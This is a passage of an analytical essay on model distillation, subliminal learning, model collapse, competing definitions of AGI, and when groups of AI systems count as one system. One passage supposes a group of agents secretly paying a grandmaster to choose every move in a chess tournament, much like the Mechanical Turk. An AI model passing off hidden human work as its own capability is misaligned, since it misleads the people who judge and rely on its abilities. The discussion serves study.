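A model can also gain an ability by training on another model's outputs that are unrelated to that ability. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then used images of random noise to train a student network to copy some of the first network's other outputs, which had nothing to do with digits. The student then recognised more than half of real digits correctly, but only if both networks had started from the same weights.

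In language models, the effect looks fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in models trained with LoRA, which saves computation by freezing a model's weights and training a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording of the instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its favourite animal when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in 12.9% when it had none.

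The digit experiment didn't use LoRA, so Nief and colleagues' title may be too broad. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so it is unclear whether the paper's explanation applies to the GPT models that Cloud and colleagues tested. In any case, subliminal learning could make related models more alike in ways that filtering the data would miss, but it is unlikely to spread skills between models from different companies.

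### Model collapse

If models keep learning from other models, errors and omissions could build up over generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Keeping 10% of the original data in each generation greatly reduced the damage.

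A simple calculation shows how information gets lost. Take 100 samples from a normal distribution and fit a new one to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the average and variance that make the samples most probable. Then take 100 samples from the fitted distribution, fit another, and repeat. Maximum likelihood slightly underestimates the variance, because it measures how far the samples are from their own average instead of the true one. The expected variance therefore falls by 1% per generation, and after 100 generations it is

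0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of its original value. Most runs do worse than this. A few lucky runs raise the average, and the median variance is only about 13%.

A fall in variance affects rare cases most. About one sample in 370 from the original distribution is more than three standard deviations from the average. If the average stays the same and the variance falls to 37%, only about one in 1.4 million is that far from the average. For a language model, a rare case might be an unusual disease or a programming language that few people use.

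Keeping the old data almost stops the loss. Suppose each generation fits its distribution to all the samples so far, including the original 100. By generation t, the newest samples are 1/t of the total, and the expected variance shrinks by a fraction of 1/(100t²). The reduction is 1% in the first generation, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, or about 1.64, the expected variance never falls below about 98.4% of the original.

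In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models and in models that generate images and molecules. Errors kept growing when each generation's data replaced the previous generation's, but stayed limited when the data accumulated. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends their mathematical result to a wide family of statistical models. If data accumulate, the error stays below about 1.64 times the error of training on the original data alone.

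However, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. A model whose error stays 1.64 times too high avoids ever-growing error, but it has still collapsed under a strict definition that counts any increase. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several such definitions, including one that counts only the loss of rare cases.

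Training on the web is more like adding machine text to human text than replacing it, because developers can still use human text they collected years ago. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) explains that the proportion of human text can keep falling without making errors grow forever. Developers can also filter machine text. For example, when a proof checker rejects a model's wrong proofs, the remaining ones contain information the model didn't have, so training on them can improve it.

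### When many models learn from each other

Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether degradation occurs only when a model trains on its own outputs, or also when many different models train on a shared web. Adding more models to the normal distribution example suggests that diversity helps at first but has a drawback. Suppose ten models each fit a distribution to 100 samples drawn at random from the combined output of all ten, with no old data kept. The expected variance of the combined output then falls by 0.1% per generation, leaving about 90% after 100 generations, compared with 37% for a single model.

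But after a single generation of shared training, differences between the models' averages account for less than 1% of the total variance, however far apart they started. The group still covers nearly everything it did before, but now each model does too, so the capability is no longer divided among them.

Real models would converge more slowly, because they don't train only on one another's outputs and their developers also have private data. Still, the calculation shows that models can become alike even when the text on the web is varied. Each model in the example learns what the others have learned, which prevents collapse but also makes the models more alike.

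### Students that surpass their teachers

A student model that learns from several teachers can be better than any of them, often only because it combines their skills. A student that learned mathematics from one model and translation from another would have a higher average across the two subjects than either teacher, even if it was slightly worse in each subject than the better teacher. That fits the view that distillation gathers existing capability in one model.

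Cases in which all the teachers do the same task give better evidence of something new. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained ten speech recognition models that differed only in their random starting weights. One such model classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, and averaging the predictions of all ten raised this to 61.1%. A single student model trained on the averaged predictions scored 60.8%, keeping most of the group's advantage.

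Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report a larger gain in *Transcendence* (2024), although their model learned from people rather than other models. They trained it on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at a level of about 1500. Weak players make different mistakes, so a good move is often the most common one, even if most players miss such moves at some point in a game. A model that always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability avoids many of those mistakes. Training on games by players rated up to 1500 brought no similar improvement, possibly because their mistakes were less varied.

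In both cases, the student did better because its teachers' mistakes partly cancelled out. A vote among the teachers could have had a similar effect, so the student's gain came from combining them. Differences between teachers are therefore valuable, but distillation reduces them. Once the best models have all learned from one another, they make more of the same mistakes, and the next student gains less from combining them.

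A student can also gain a capability that a router can't get from the same teachers, and that capability is held in a single model. For example, a student that learned from both the translation model and the circuit model might be able to read the circuit diagram labelled in Portuguese, which neither teacher can read.

So a group's advantage in any one skill may not last long. If a rival can match most of a frontier model's abilities within four to seven months, a developer that owns all of its specialists can probably combine them sooner. The group's advantage lasts longer when its members have something, such as private records, that never appears in outputs a developer can collect, or when new specialists appear faster than developers can train on their work.

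## Which definitions of AGI a group of systems could meet

Developers can train one model on the outputs of many specialist systems, so a group of specialists may be ahead of any single model by only a few months. Whether the group would count as AGI during those months depends on the definition. Some definitions are based on the work a system gets done, and others on its abilities or how quickly it learns.

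OpenAI's charter (2018) defines AGI by economic value. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) compares systems with skilled adults. *Universal Intelligence* (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, 2007) measures success in every environment a computer could simulate. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (François Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores ten cognitive abilities.

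| Definition | What it measures | What a group would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Outperform people at most of it, largely without their help |
| Levels of AGI | Performance compared with skilled adults | Match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills |
| Legg and Hutter | Success across all computable environments | There is no pass mark, but a group can have a score |
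| Chollet | Efficiency in learning new skills | Learn unfamiliar tasks from about as little experience as a person needs |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | Get full marks in all ten |

### Economic value and skilled work

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes the OpenAI charter's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A group of systems could meet this definition even if no single model could do all the work, since a company can use one model to check its accounts and another to translate a contract. The autonomy requirement is harder to meet, because a network in which people still handle the difficult cases would not qualify. Much valuable work is also physical, so the group would probably need robots as well as language models.

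Some other economic tests are easier for a group to pass. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the share of human jobs that programs can do acceptably. A thousand programs that each do one job would raise that share as much as one program that does all thousand. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar propose testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, and OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated $100 billion in profit as a sign of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also earn billions. A group of narrow trading programs might also earn billions without being any more general.

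Morris and colleagues call a system "Competent AGI" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. Higher levels start at the 90th and 99th percentiles. "Skilled" means having the skill being tested, so the system is compared with translators at translation and with mathematicians at writing proofs. No one person reaches the median in most such fields. The standard is closer to what a large firm can do than to what an individual can do, so it suits a group of specialized systems.

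Morris and colleagues also judge systems by what they can do rather than how they work internally, so their definition doesn't exclude a group. Their requirement that a system can learn new skills is harder for a group to meet. A router with a fixed list of specialists can't learn new skills, however good the specialists are. At least one member would have to be a good general learner, and that member might itself be close to general intelligence.

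In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models "Emerging AGI", the lowest level on their scale. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which relies on sources from 2024 and 2025, no public system had reached the Competent level. Both ratings predate the models of 2026.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

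Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything observed so far.
- μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every computable environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment.

A group that produces one action at a time is an agent in this sense, and the formula doesn't limit its computing power. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, considers Legg and Hutter's paper the best argument he knows for universal intelligence.

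The weights also mean that specialists add little to a group's score. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe than another counts for only about a millionth as much. Describing the rules of a tax system would probably take many thousands more bits than describing a simple guessing game, so adding an expert on that tax system would barely change the score. People who care about AGI mostly care about complicated work like this, so the measure is a poor guide to whether a group of specialists is general in the usual sense.

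### Efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet measures intelligence by how much skill a system gains on unfamiliar tasks relative to its prior knowledge and experience. If two players reach the same level at a new game, one after 20 moves and the other after 20,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure. He argues that skill alone is not intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

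The skill a specialist brings to a group is prior knowledge, so adding the specialist lets the group do more but doesn't make it better at learning. Of the five definitions, this one is the least favourable to a group assembled from existing specialists.

A group could still qualify if its members learned faster by sharing what they found. Park and colleagues tested their teams on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as testing how agents deal with novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. According to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, the score is the square of an AI's efficiency relative to a person's. If a person needs 10 steps and the AI takes 100, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%.

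A group's score depends on whose steps are counted. Suppose five agents each play their own copy of a game for 20 steps, sharing what they learn, and one of them finishes. Counting only that agent's steps gives (10/20)², or 25%, while counting all 100 steps gives (10/100)², or 1%. Chollet's definition fits the second count better, since the winner benefited from everyone's experience. A team may then have no advantage, as Park and colleagues found when five agents had to share one agent's allowance of actions.

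Single models have improved quickly on these games. Every leading model scored below 1% when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% that summer. Later models such as GPT-6 Astra now do well. But the same paper reports that part of Opus 5's gain did not carry over to Witness, an independent set of puzzles, where Opus 5 was statistically tied with two other models. Training on similar games might explain this. If so, some of the improvement came from prior knowledge, which Chollet's measure is meant to discount.

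### Ten cognitive abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI on ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental test results rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The table gives the scores they published in October 2025.

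| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A group of these two models would still score 57, because GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 at everything measured. One would expect this of a model and its successor, so it is weak evidence about models from different companies.

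Hendrycks and colleagues write that their definition of AGI is about the abilities of one well-educated person, not a "superhuman aggregate" of everyone's knowledge. This standard doesn't exclude a group of machines that meets it together, although the definition refers to "an AI".

As of August 2026, the website run by Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published scores for newer models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which appeared in November, still used the 2025 figures. These scores are a historical record, and the best models today may not have the same gaps as GPT-5.

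*From BERT to Frontier Agents* describes more recent differences between models. In summer 2026, Claude Opus 5 led in design-oriented coding and computer use, Claude Fable 5 in work on large codebases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in long professional tasks. On the paper's set of benchmarks, a router choosing between only Sol and Fable 5 achieved all of the gain available from routing. These differences are between strong models and mostly in software work, so they don't show that one model can fill a gap in another's memory or hearing.

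### Combining two profiles

A group can have a better profile than its members. Suppose model A scores 90 out of 100 in writing, 20 in mathematics and 80 in vision, while model B scores 40, 90 and 10. The arithmetic mean adds the three scores and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root, so a single low score lowers it much more.

| | Writing | Mathematics | Vision | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
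|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 20 | 80 | 63 | 52 |
| Model B | 40 | 90 | 10 | 47 | 33 |
| Better model in each domain | 90 | 90 | 80 | 87 | 87 |

The group gains more on the geometric mean because each model has a weakness that the other covers. If we add a fourth domain, long-term memory, in which both models score zero, the group's arithmetic mean falls to 65, still above A's 47.5 and B's 35. But its geometric mean is zero, the same as theirs, because choosing between two models can't raise the score in a domain where both score zero.

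The calculation assumes a perfect router, and a real one would lower the group's scores. But 87 could be too low if the models succeed at different tasks within a domain. Two models that each score 50 in mathematics, one by solving all the algebra and the other all the geometry, could together score 100.

A more serious assumption is that each task needs only one ability. Suppose the scores are percentage chances of success and a report requires both writing and mathematics, with success at one independent of success at the other. A would succeed 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, of the time and B 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. A router that has to give the whole report to one model could do no better than 36%. The group would reach 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, only if B did the mathematics and passed the results to A without losing anything.

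Hendrycks and colleagues accept that most complex tasks need several abilities. Following a film, for example, takes hearing, vision and working memory. A profile assembled from several models' best scores can therefore look like an educated adult's even if the group is much worse than an adult at following a film.

### How much a weakness should count

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean lets strengths hide serious weaknesses. The proposed alternative uses a family of generalised means:

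Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This reduces GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (Hendrycks and colleagues now give GPT-5 57%.)

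Fourati gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, although its score of zero in one domain should make the mean zero. The mean is positive only because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With the ten scores in the table above, replacing the zero with 0.0001% gives a mean of about 15%, while replacing it with 1% gives about 39%. Because the result depends so heavily on an arbitrary choice, reporting the zero is more informative.

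Under a geometric mean, one new member could raise a group's score a lot. If GPT-5's score for storing long-term memories rose from 0% to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%. In theory, a group could make the same gain by adding a model that scored 30% for memory storage and 0% for everything else.

But a memory specialist differs from a translation specialist because the other abilities depend on memory. Suppose the memory specialist learned a company's new accounting rules last week. This helps the mathematics model only if the specialist identifies the rules as relevant to the current task and passes them on in a form the mathematics model can use. A router that only sends memory questions to the memory model would improve the group's score without making the group better at accounting.

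Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system's strength in one area hides a weakness in another. Their examples are very long contexts that stand in for long-term memory, and search tools that make up for unreliable recall. They would probably also count agents passing notes to each other as a contortion. However, they suggest that real long-term memory could be an added module that keeps adjusting a model's weights. A group whose members kept learning in this way would more plausibly meet their definition than one that relied on shared files.

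The choice of domains also affects a group's score. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, an earlier list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and physical coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, left out the six physical or sensory ones. If they had kept smell, almost any group of language models would score zero in one more domain.

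### The claim that single models already qualify

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. If they are right, single models have already reached general intelligence, so a group of systems can no longer be the first to reach it, and the remaining question is how much further a group could go.

Their article appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. According to Johnson, a writer at the University of California, they look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance within each. They describe three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and conversation, the second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They conclude that leading language models have reached the first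 two, and note that few people reach the third.

Chen and colleagues argue that we credit other people with general intelligence on weaker evidence than this, and without looking inside their heads. They also argue that slow learning doesn't count against a model, because a chess master who took ten years to become one plays just as well as one who took a single year. Chollet's definition implies that slow learning does count, so someone who accepts their argument has to give up his measure, at least as a requirement for AGI.

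Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the argument to functionalism, the view that a mind is defined by how it works rather than what it is made of.

On Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story objects that Chen and colleagues change their standard. They start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but dismiss tasks that need a body as biased towards humans. Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, argues that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, because a large enough table of questions and answers could give the right reply every time, yet nobody would call it intelligent.

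Maudlin's objection is stronger against some groups than against single models. A directory of a million narrow programs, with a router that picks one for each request, resembles his table, except that it looks up programs instead of answers. A group is less like a table if its members work out together how to do something none of them has seen before. But if Maudlin is right that no output can settle the matter by itself, experiments on what groups achieve can't settle it either.

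The usefulness of the patchwork hypothesis depends on how demanding the definition of AGI is. Single models have probably already met the standard set by Chen and colleagues. If AGI requires full marks in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities, even a group of models fails when every member lacks long-term memory. The hypothesis is most useful for a standard between these two, where each member falls short in a different area.

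### Whether the answer only reflects the definition

One could object that this analysis is only about definitions, not about AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a "thick concept", meaning a term that, like "health", we use both to describe something and to call it good. People who disagree about which abilities are worth having will therefore also disagree about what counts as intelligent. OpenAI's definition, for example, excludes unpaid work. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, while Steve Wozniak's proposed test requires a machine to go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee.

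*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses several definitions of AGI to assess the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological testing or learning new skills. Under an economic definition, the result was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

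Small changes in wording can matter. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers forecast an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. But they didn't forecast an even chance of full automation of labour until 2116.

Some researchers would stop using AGI as a goal or a milestone. *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) argues that the term creates a false impression of agreement and calls for more specific goals. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no single level of capability would bring sudden economic effects, because businesses take years or decades to adopt a technology. If they are right, it matters little whether a group of systems or a single model reaches a given level of capability first.

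### Testing a formal version of the objection

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) tries to prove that AGI has no absolute meaning. In Majumdar's framework, a claim that an agent is an AGI is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to measure performance, and the agent's budget. One theorem shows that the mix of tasks matters because an agent that fails at even one task will do badly on a mix that consists only of that task. The theorem is correct and also applies to groups, since a group can always fail on a mix of tasks that every member fails.

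Some of the other claims are too strong, including Majumdar's claim that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop an agent from counting as an AGI. Suppose the definition allows an agent to fail 5% of tasks, and the agent currently fails 2%. Changing a share d of the mix can raise its failure rate to at most 2% + d, so no change smaller than 3 percentage points can disqualify it. Majumdar's own proof uses a change larger than the allowed failure rate, which in this example means more than 5 percentage points.

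A similar theorem concerns robustness, meaning that an agent still does well when tasks change slightly. Majumdar argues that the guarantee of robustness fails if a change harms performance on any share of tasks above zero. This proof works only if the definition of robustness allows no failures. If the definition allows worse performance on 10% of tasks, a change that harms performance on 1% does not break the guarantee.

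Majumdar also claims that no program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. The claim relies on Rice's theorem, by which no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about what other programs compute in every case. The difficulty comes from programs that may run forever. Majumdar's agents have limited budgets, though, so a tester could run an agent on each task in a finite list until it finished or its budget ran out, then count the successes. With an unlimited supply of tasks, a random sample can't distinguish a success rate of 95% from one of 94.99%, but can easily distinguish 95% from 80%.

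Two of Majumdar's requirements for AGI are more useful for thinking about groups. The first is transfer, meaning that practice on some tasks must improve performance on new ones. A collection of independent skills could meet this requirement, although Majumdar says it could not. A translation model and a circuit model could each practise on its own kind of task, and the group would get better at new tasks of both kinds even though neither model learned from the other.

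The other requirement is composition. An agent that can do two tasks separately should usually be able to do a task that combines them, with a reasonable increase in resources. A router would fail this test on the circuit diagram labelled in Portuguese, while a group whose members exchanged information could pass. A definition of AGI without this requirement would be much too easy for a group to meet, because a collection of specialists could qualify without being able to use their skills together.

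### Questions that don't need the word

The objection from definitions is strongest against a bare claim that a group is, or isn't, an AGI. More specific questions can be answered without defining AGI. For example, can five particular models together complete at least 90% of the tasks on a published list covering law, medicine and engineering, for no more than $100 per task? Can any one of them complete more than 60% on the same budget?

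If a group of systems completes 380 of 400 tasks drawn at random from a very long list, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on the whole list is about 92% to 97%. Testers could also include tasks that combine fields, and measure how much the group's performance drops when the tasks change slightly.

Someone still has to choose the tasks, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that this choice depends on what people value. But if the list is public, a doctor who thinks it leaves out the hardest part of medicine can add the missing tasks and run the test again.

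## When many systems count as one

A public list of tasks defines what a group of systems has to do, but it doesn't specify which systems belong to the group. If testers can count any systems they like, "distributed AGI" is too easy to achieve, because all the world's programs, databases and experts together can already do almost any task people can do. If testers count only systems that work closely together under one controller, the group looks like ordinary AGI with many parts, much as a mixture-of-experts model is one model.

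### Who does the choosing

We can describe any collection as one system with an input and an output, but the description adds nothing to what the collection can do. For example, a list of every eight-digit number contains the answer to every question whose answer is an eight-digit number. The list can't do arithmetic, because someone still has to pick the right entry. Picking one of N equally likely entries takes log₂ N bits of information. For 100 million numbers that is about 26.6 bits, which is all the information in the answer, so whoever picks the entry has to work out the whole answer.

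A group of specialist models is more useful than the list, because each model works out its answer. Picking one of ten specialists takes at most 3.3 bits of information, but even that can be hard to get, and good routers often fail to pick the model that would have succeeded. If a person reads ten answers and keeps the right one, part of the capability belongs to the person.

A group of systems deserves credit for a result only if the group itself selects which members work on the task and which answer to return. The group must also have a definite membership and a way to receive the task. These requirements exclude "all the software in the world", because there is nowhere to send it a question.

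### Humanity as a general intelligence

One could argue that humanity with its computers is already a general intelligence, so spreading intelligence across a group is nothing new. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List makes the related suggestion that organisations such as firms and states are a special case of AI, running on social "hardware" instead of electronics. On this view, a large university might seem to have been an AGI for centuries, because it can do most of the cognitive tasks people can.

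List doesn't draw that conclusion. In the same article he writes that AI that matches human intelligence does not yet exist. He compares firms and machines on whether they can act on goals of their own, not on how many tasks they can do.

The claim about humanity is weak because each person is already general. Without computers, people would work more slowly but could still do the usual range of human tasks. If we took away the people instead, we would be left with the original question of what the machines can do together. Humanity shows that a group of general intelligences can do more than any one of them, but not that a group can be general when its members are not.

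Human organisations are still useful for comparison. *From AGI to ASI* describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. By that standard, a university is a benchmark for AI to beat rather than an early example of it.

### Distributed cognition

The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins made the best-known case for treating a group and its tools as one thinking system. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he described how a navigation team on a US Navy ship worked out the ship's position. No sailor could be on both sides of the ship at once, so sailors on each side measured the direction of landmarks and reported by telephone to a colleague, who wrote the numbers down. Another sailor drew them as lines on a chart, and the lines crossed at the ship's position.

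As the ship entered harbour, its gyrocompass failed, and the team had to calculate each direction from a magnetic compass:

T = C + D + V + R

The sailors calculated the true direction of the landmark, T, by adding the ship's heading by the compass (C), a correction for the ship's own magnetism (D), the difference between magnetic and true north (V), and the angle between the bow and the landmark (R). After several dozen attempts, they settled into an efficient way of dividing up the sum. Hutchins thought the team had found this arrangement before any of its members understood it.

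The sailors' example is good evidence that a group can organise its work in a way nobody planned. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because every sailor had general intelligence and could have learned to do the whole calculation.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object to the wider idea that tools can be part of a mind. They argue that a pencil doesn't think just because a mathematician uses it, and that being connected to a thinking process is different from being part of one. Robert Rupert, another philosopher, argues that we can explain the same behaviour more simply by saying a mind makes heavy use of its surroundings.

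Their objections are about where thinking takes place, so a tester can still measure what a team achieves with its instruments. But the objections do show what is wrong with one argument for patchwork AGI, which treats two agents as one system just because they can exchange messages.

### Group agency

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and the philosopher Philip Pettit asked instead whether a group can have beliefs and goals of its own. They define an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it wants things to be, and the ability to act on both. They argue that some organised groups meet this definition.

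One reason given for counting many systems as one is that a group can hold a judgement that none of its members holds. Suppose three AI agents assess a bridge design, and the group should approve it only if it is strong, legal and affordable.

| | Strong? | Legal? | Affordable? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
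| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The agents unanimously reject the design if they vote on approval, but they approve it if they vote on each requirement and follow the results. The group's decision depends on its rules as well as its members' opinions.

The rules can also affect how often the group is right. Suppose the design meets all three requirements, and each agent independently judges each requirement correctly 80% of the time. One agent gets all three right 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. A majority of three agents is right about any one requirement 89.6% of the time, so the group gets all three right 0.896³, or 72%, of the time. A single agent could get a similar gain by making several independent attempts.

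List's main argument for taking group agents seriously is that social scientists can't explain the behaviour of firms and states without treating them as agents. He argues that if an idea is indispensable to our best explanations, we have provisional grounds for believing that it describes something real. Not every group is an agent. The pedestrians on a street are not, and neither are workers on strike, even though the strikers act together and achieve something none of them could achieve alone.

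Critics doubt that we need the idea. Kirk Ludwig, for example, argues in *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016) that we can explain what groups do through the intentions of their members. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026), Spiegel contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who used experiments to study how people came to coordinate their intentions.

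We can address questions about AGI without settling this dispute, because agency and capability are different. A committee can have clear beliefs and goals and still be incompetent, while the strikers have a joint capability without forming a group agent. Group agency matters mainly for definitions of AGI that require autonomy, such as the one in OpenAI's charter.

### Four conditions and four cases

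These theories suggest four conditions for treating several AI systems as one:

- Members can reliably use one another's abilities when they need them.
- They share a memory, so that what one learns is available to the others.
- They work towards a common goal.
- The group's success depends on their interaction.

None of these conditions is enough by itself to make a group count as one system. A cloud company's customers can all reliably use its computers, and a chess game depends on how two rivals interact. Not every condition is necessary, either. A baker and a miller can produce bread together without sharing a goal, because each wants money. The conditions are more useful as a guide to how closely a group resembles a single system.

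| Case | Reliable access | Shared memory | Common goal | Depends on interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One product with a router | Yes | Often, through the conversation history | Yes | No |
| A team of copies of one model | Yes | Yes, through a log or forum | Yes | Sometimes |
| A market of agents with different owners | For buyers who can pay | Mostly reviews and payment records | No | Often |
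| Models linked only by the web | No | Public pages | No | Rarely |

A product with a router is one system for most purposes, because one company operates it, users send their questions to one place, and the router selects which model answers. Its capability is still divided among its models, so it will fail at a task that needs two models' skills at once.

The groups that most easily count as one system are generally those whose members add the least to each other's abilities. A team of copies can meet all four conditions, and Tomašev and colleagues expect copies to coordinate well, partly because they are less likely to work at cross purposes. But copies have the same skills, so they have the least to offer each other. Agents from different companies may have more useful differences, but they are less likely to share a memory or a goal.

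Markets of AI agents are the hardest case. Tomašev and colleagues compare them to financial markets, in which prices combine the knowledge of many traders who each pursue their own interests. They write that AGI of this kind would be a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. That description fits a market well, but a state of affairs is difficult to test. Someone has to describe the task, choose the sellers and decide whether to accept the work. If an AI agent does all this, testers can treat it and the sellers it hires as one system for that task, but if a person does it, the person supplies some of the intelligence.

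The sellers in a market may also leave, raise their prices or replace their models, so a market that can design a hospital one week might not be able to the next. If AGI is defined by what a system can routinely do, the market would have to be judged on what it can do over months rather than on one lucky combination of sellers.

Models linked only by the web don't form one system. One model may publish a lemma that another uses to prove a theorem neither could have proved alone. But the pair has no dependable joint capability, because nobody can send them a new problem and expect them to cooperate again.

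### When people are members

Tomašev and colleagues accept that including people arguably makes patchwork AGI trivial, but say that much depends on what the people do. They would still count the group as a patchwork AGI in "a weaker sense" if the AI systems set the objectives and coordinate the work, and people do only narrow specialist tasks or physical ones.

The reply works well for physical tasks. If a group of agents asks someone to collect a soil sample and take it to a laboratory, the agents may still choose the site, plan the tests and interpret the results. The same goes for an official whose signature the law requires, as long as she doesn't have to correct the agents' work first. These people provide physical labor or legal standing rather than a cognitive ability the group lacks.

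Narrow expert tasks, such as choosing chess moves, are different because a group of agents could hire a person to do them. In the 18th century, audiences watched a machine called the Mechanical Turk play chess, unaware that a skilled player was hiding inside. Similarly, a group of agents could set itself the objective of winning a chess tournament, enter it, manage the clock and pay a grandmaster to choose every move. The group would meet the condition in the reply by Tomašev and colleagues, but none of its AI members would need to be able to play chess.

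Many narrow tasks can also add up to a broad one. If a group of agents sends legal questions to lawyers, medical questions to doctors and engineering questions to engineers, each person's job is narrow, but people supply most of the group's expertise. The agents deserve credit for coordination, which is a real ability, but not for law, medicine or engineering.

A better test measures how much people's thinking contributes. Suppose a group completes 95% of a list of tasks, and in 30% of those it used a human skill that none of its AI members had. The AI systems then completed 0.95 × 0.7, or 66.5%, of the list without such help. This figure may underrate the AI systems, because they might have found another way to do some of the tasks that used human skill. Testers could check by running the test again without the human experts.

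If a group of AI systems needs people to supply whatever cognitive ability is missing, the claim that the systems have general capability is empty, even if that ability is common. So replacing the experts with people who have no special training isn't enough. An ordinary adult can notice that a photograph is upside down or that a customer is joking, and the agents may lack exactly those abilities.

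### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

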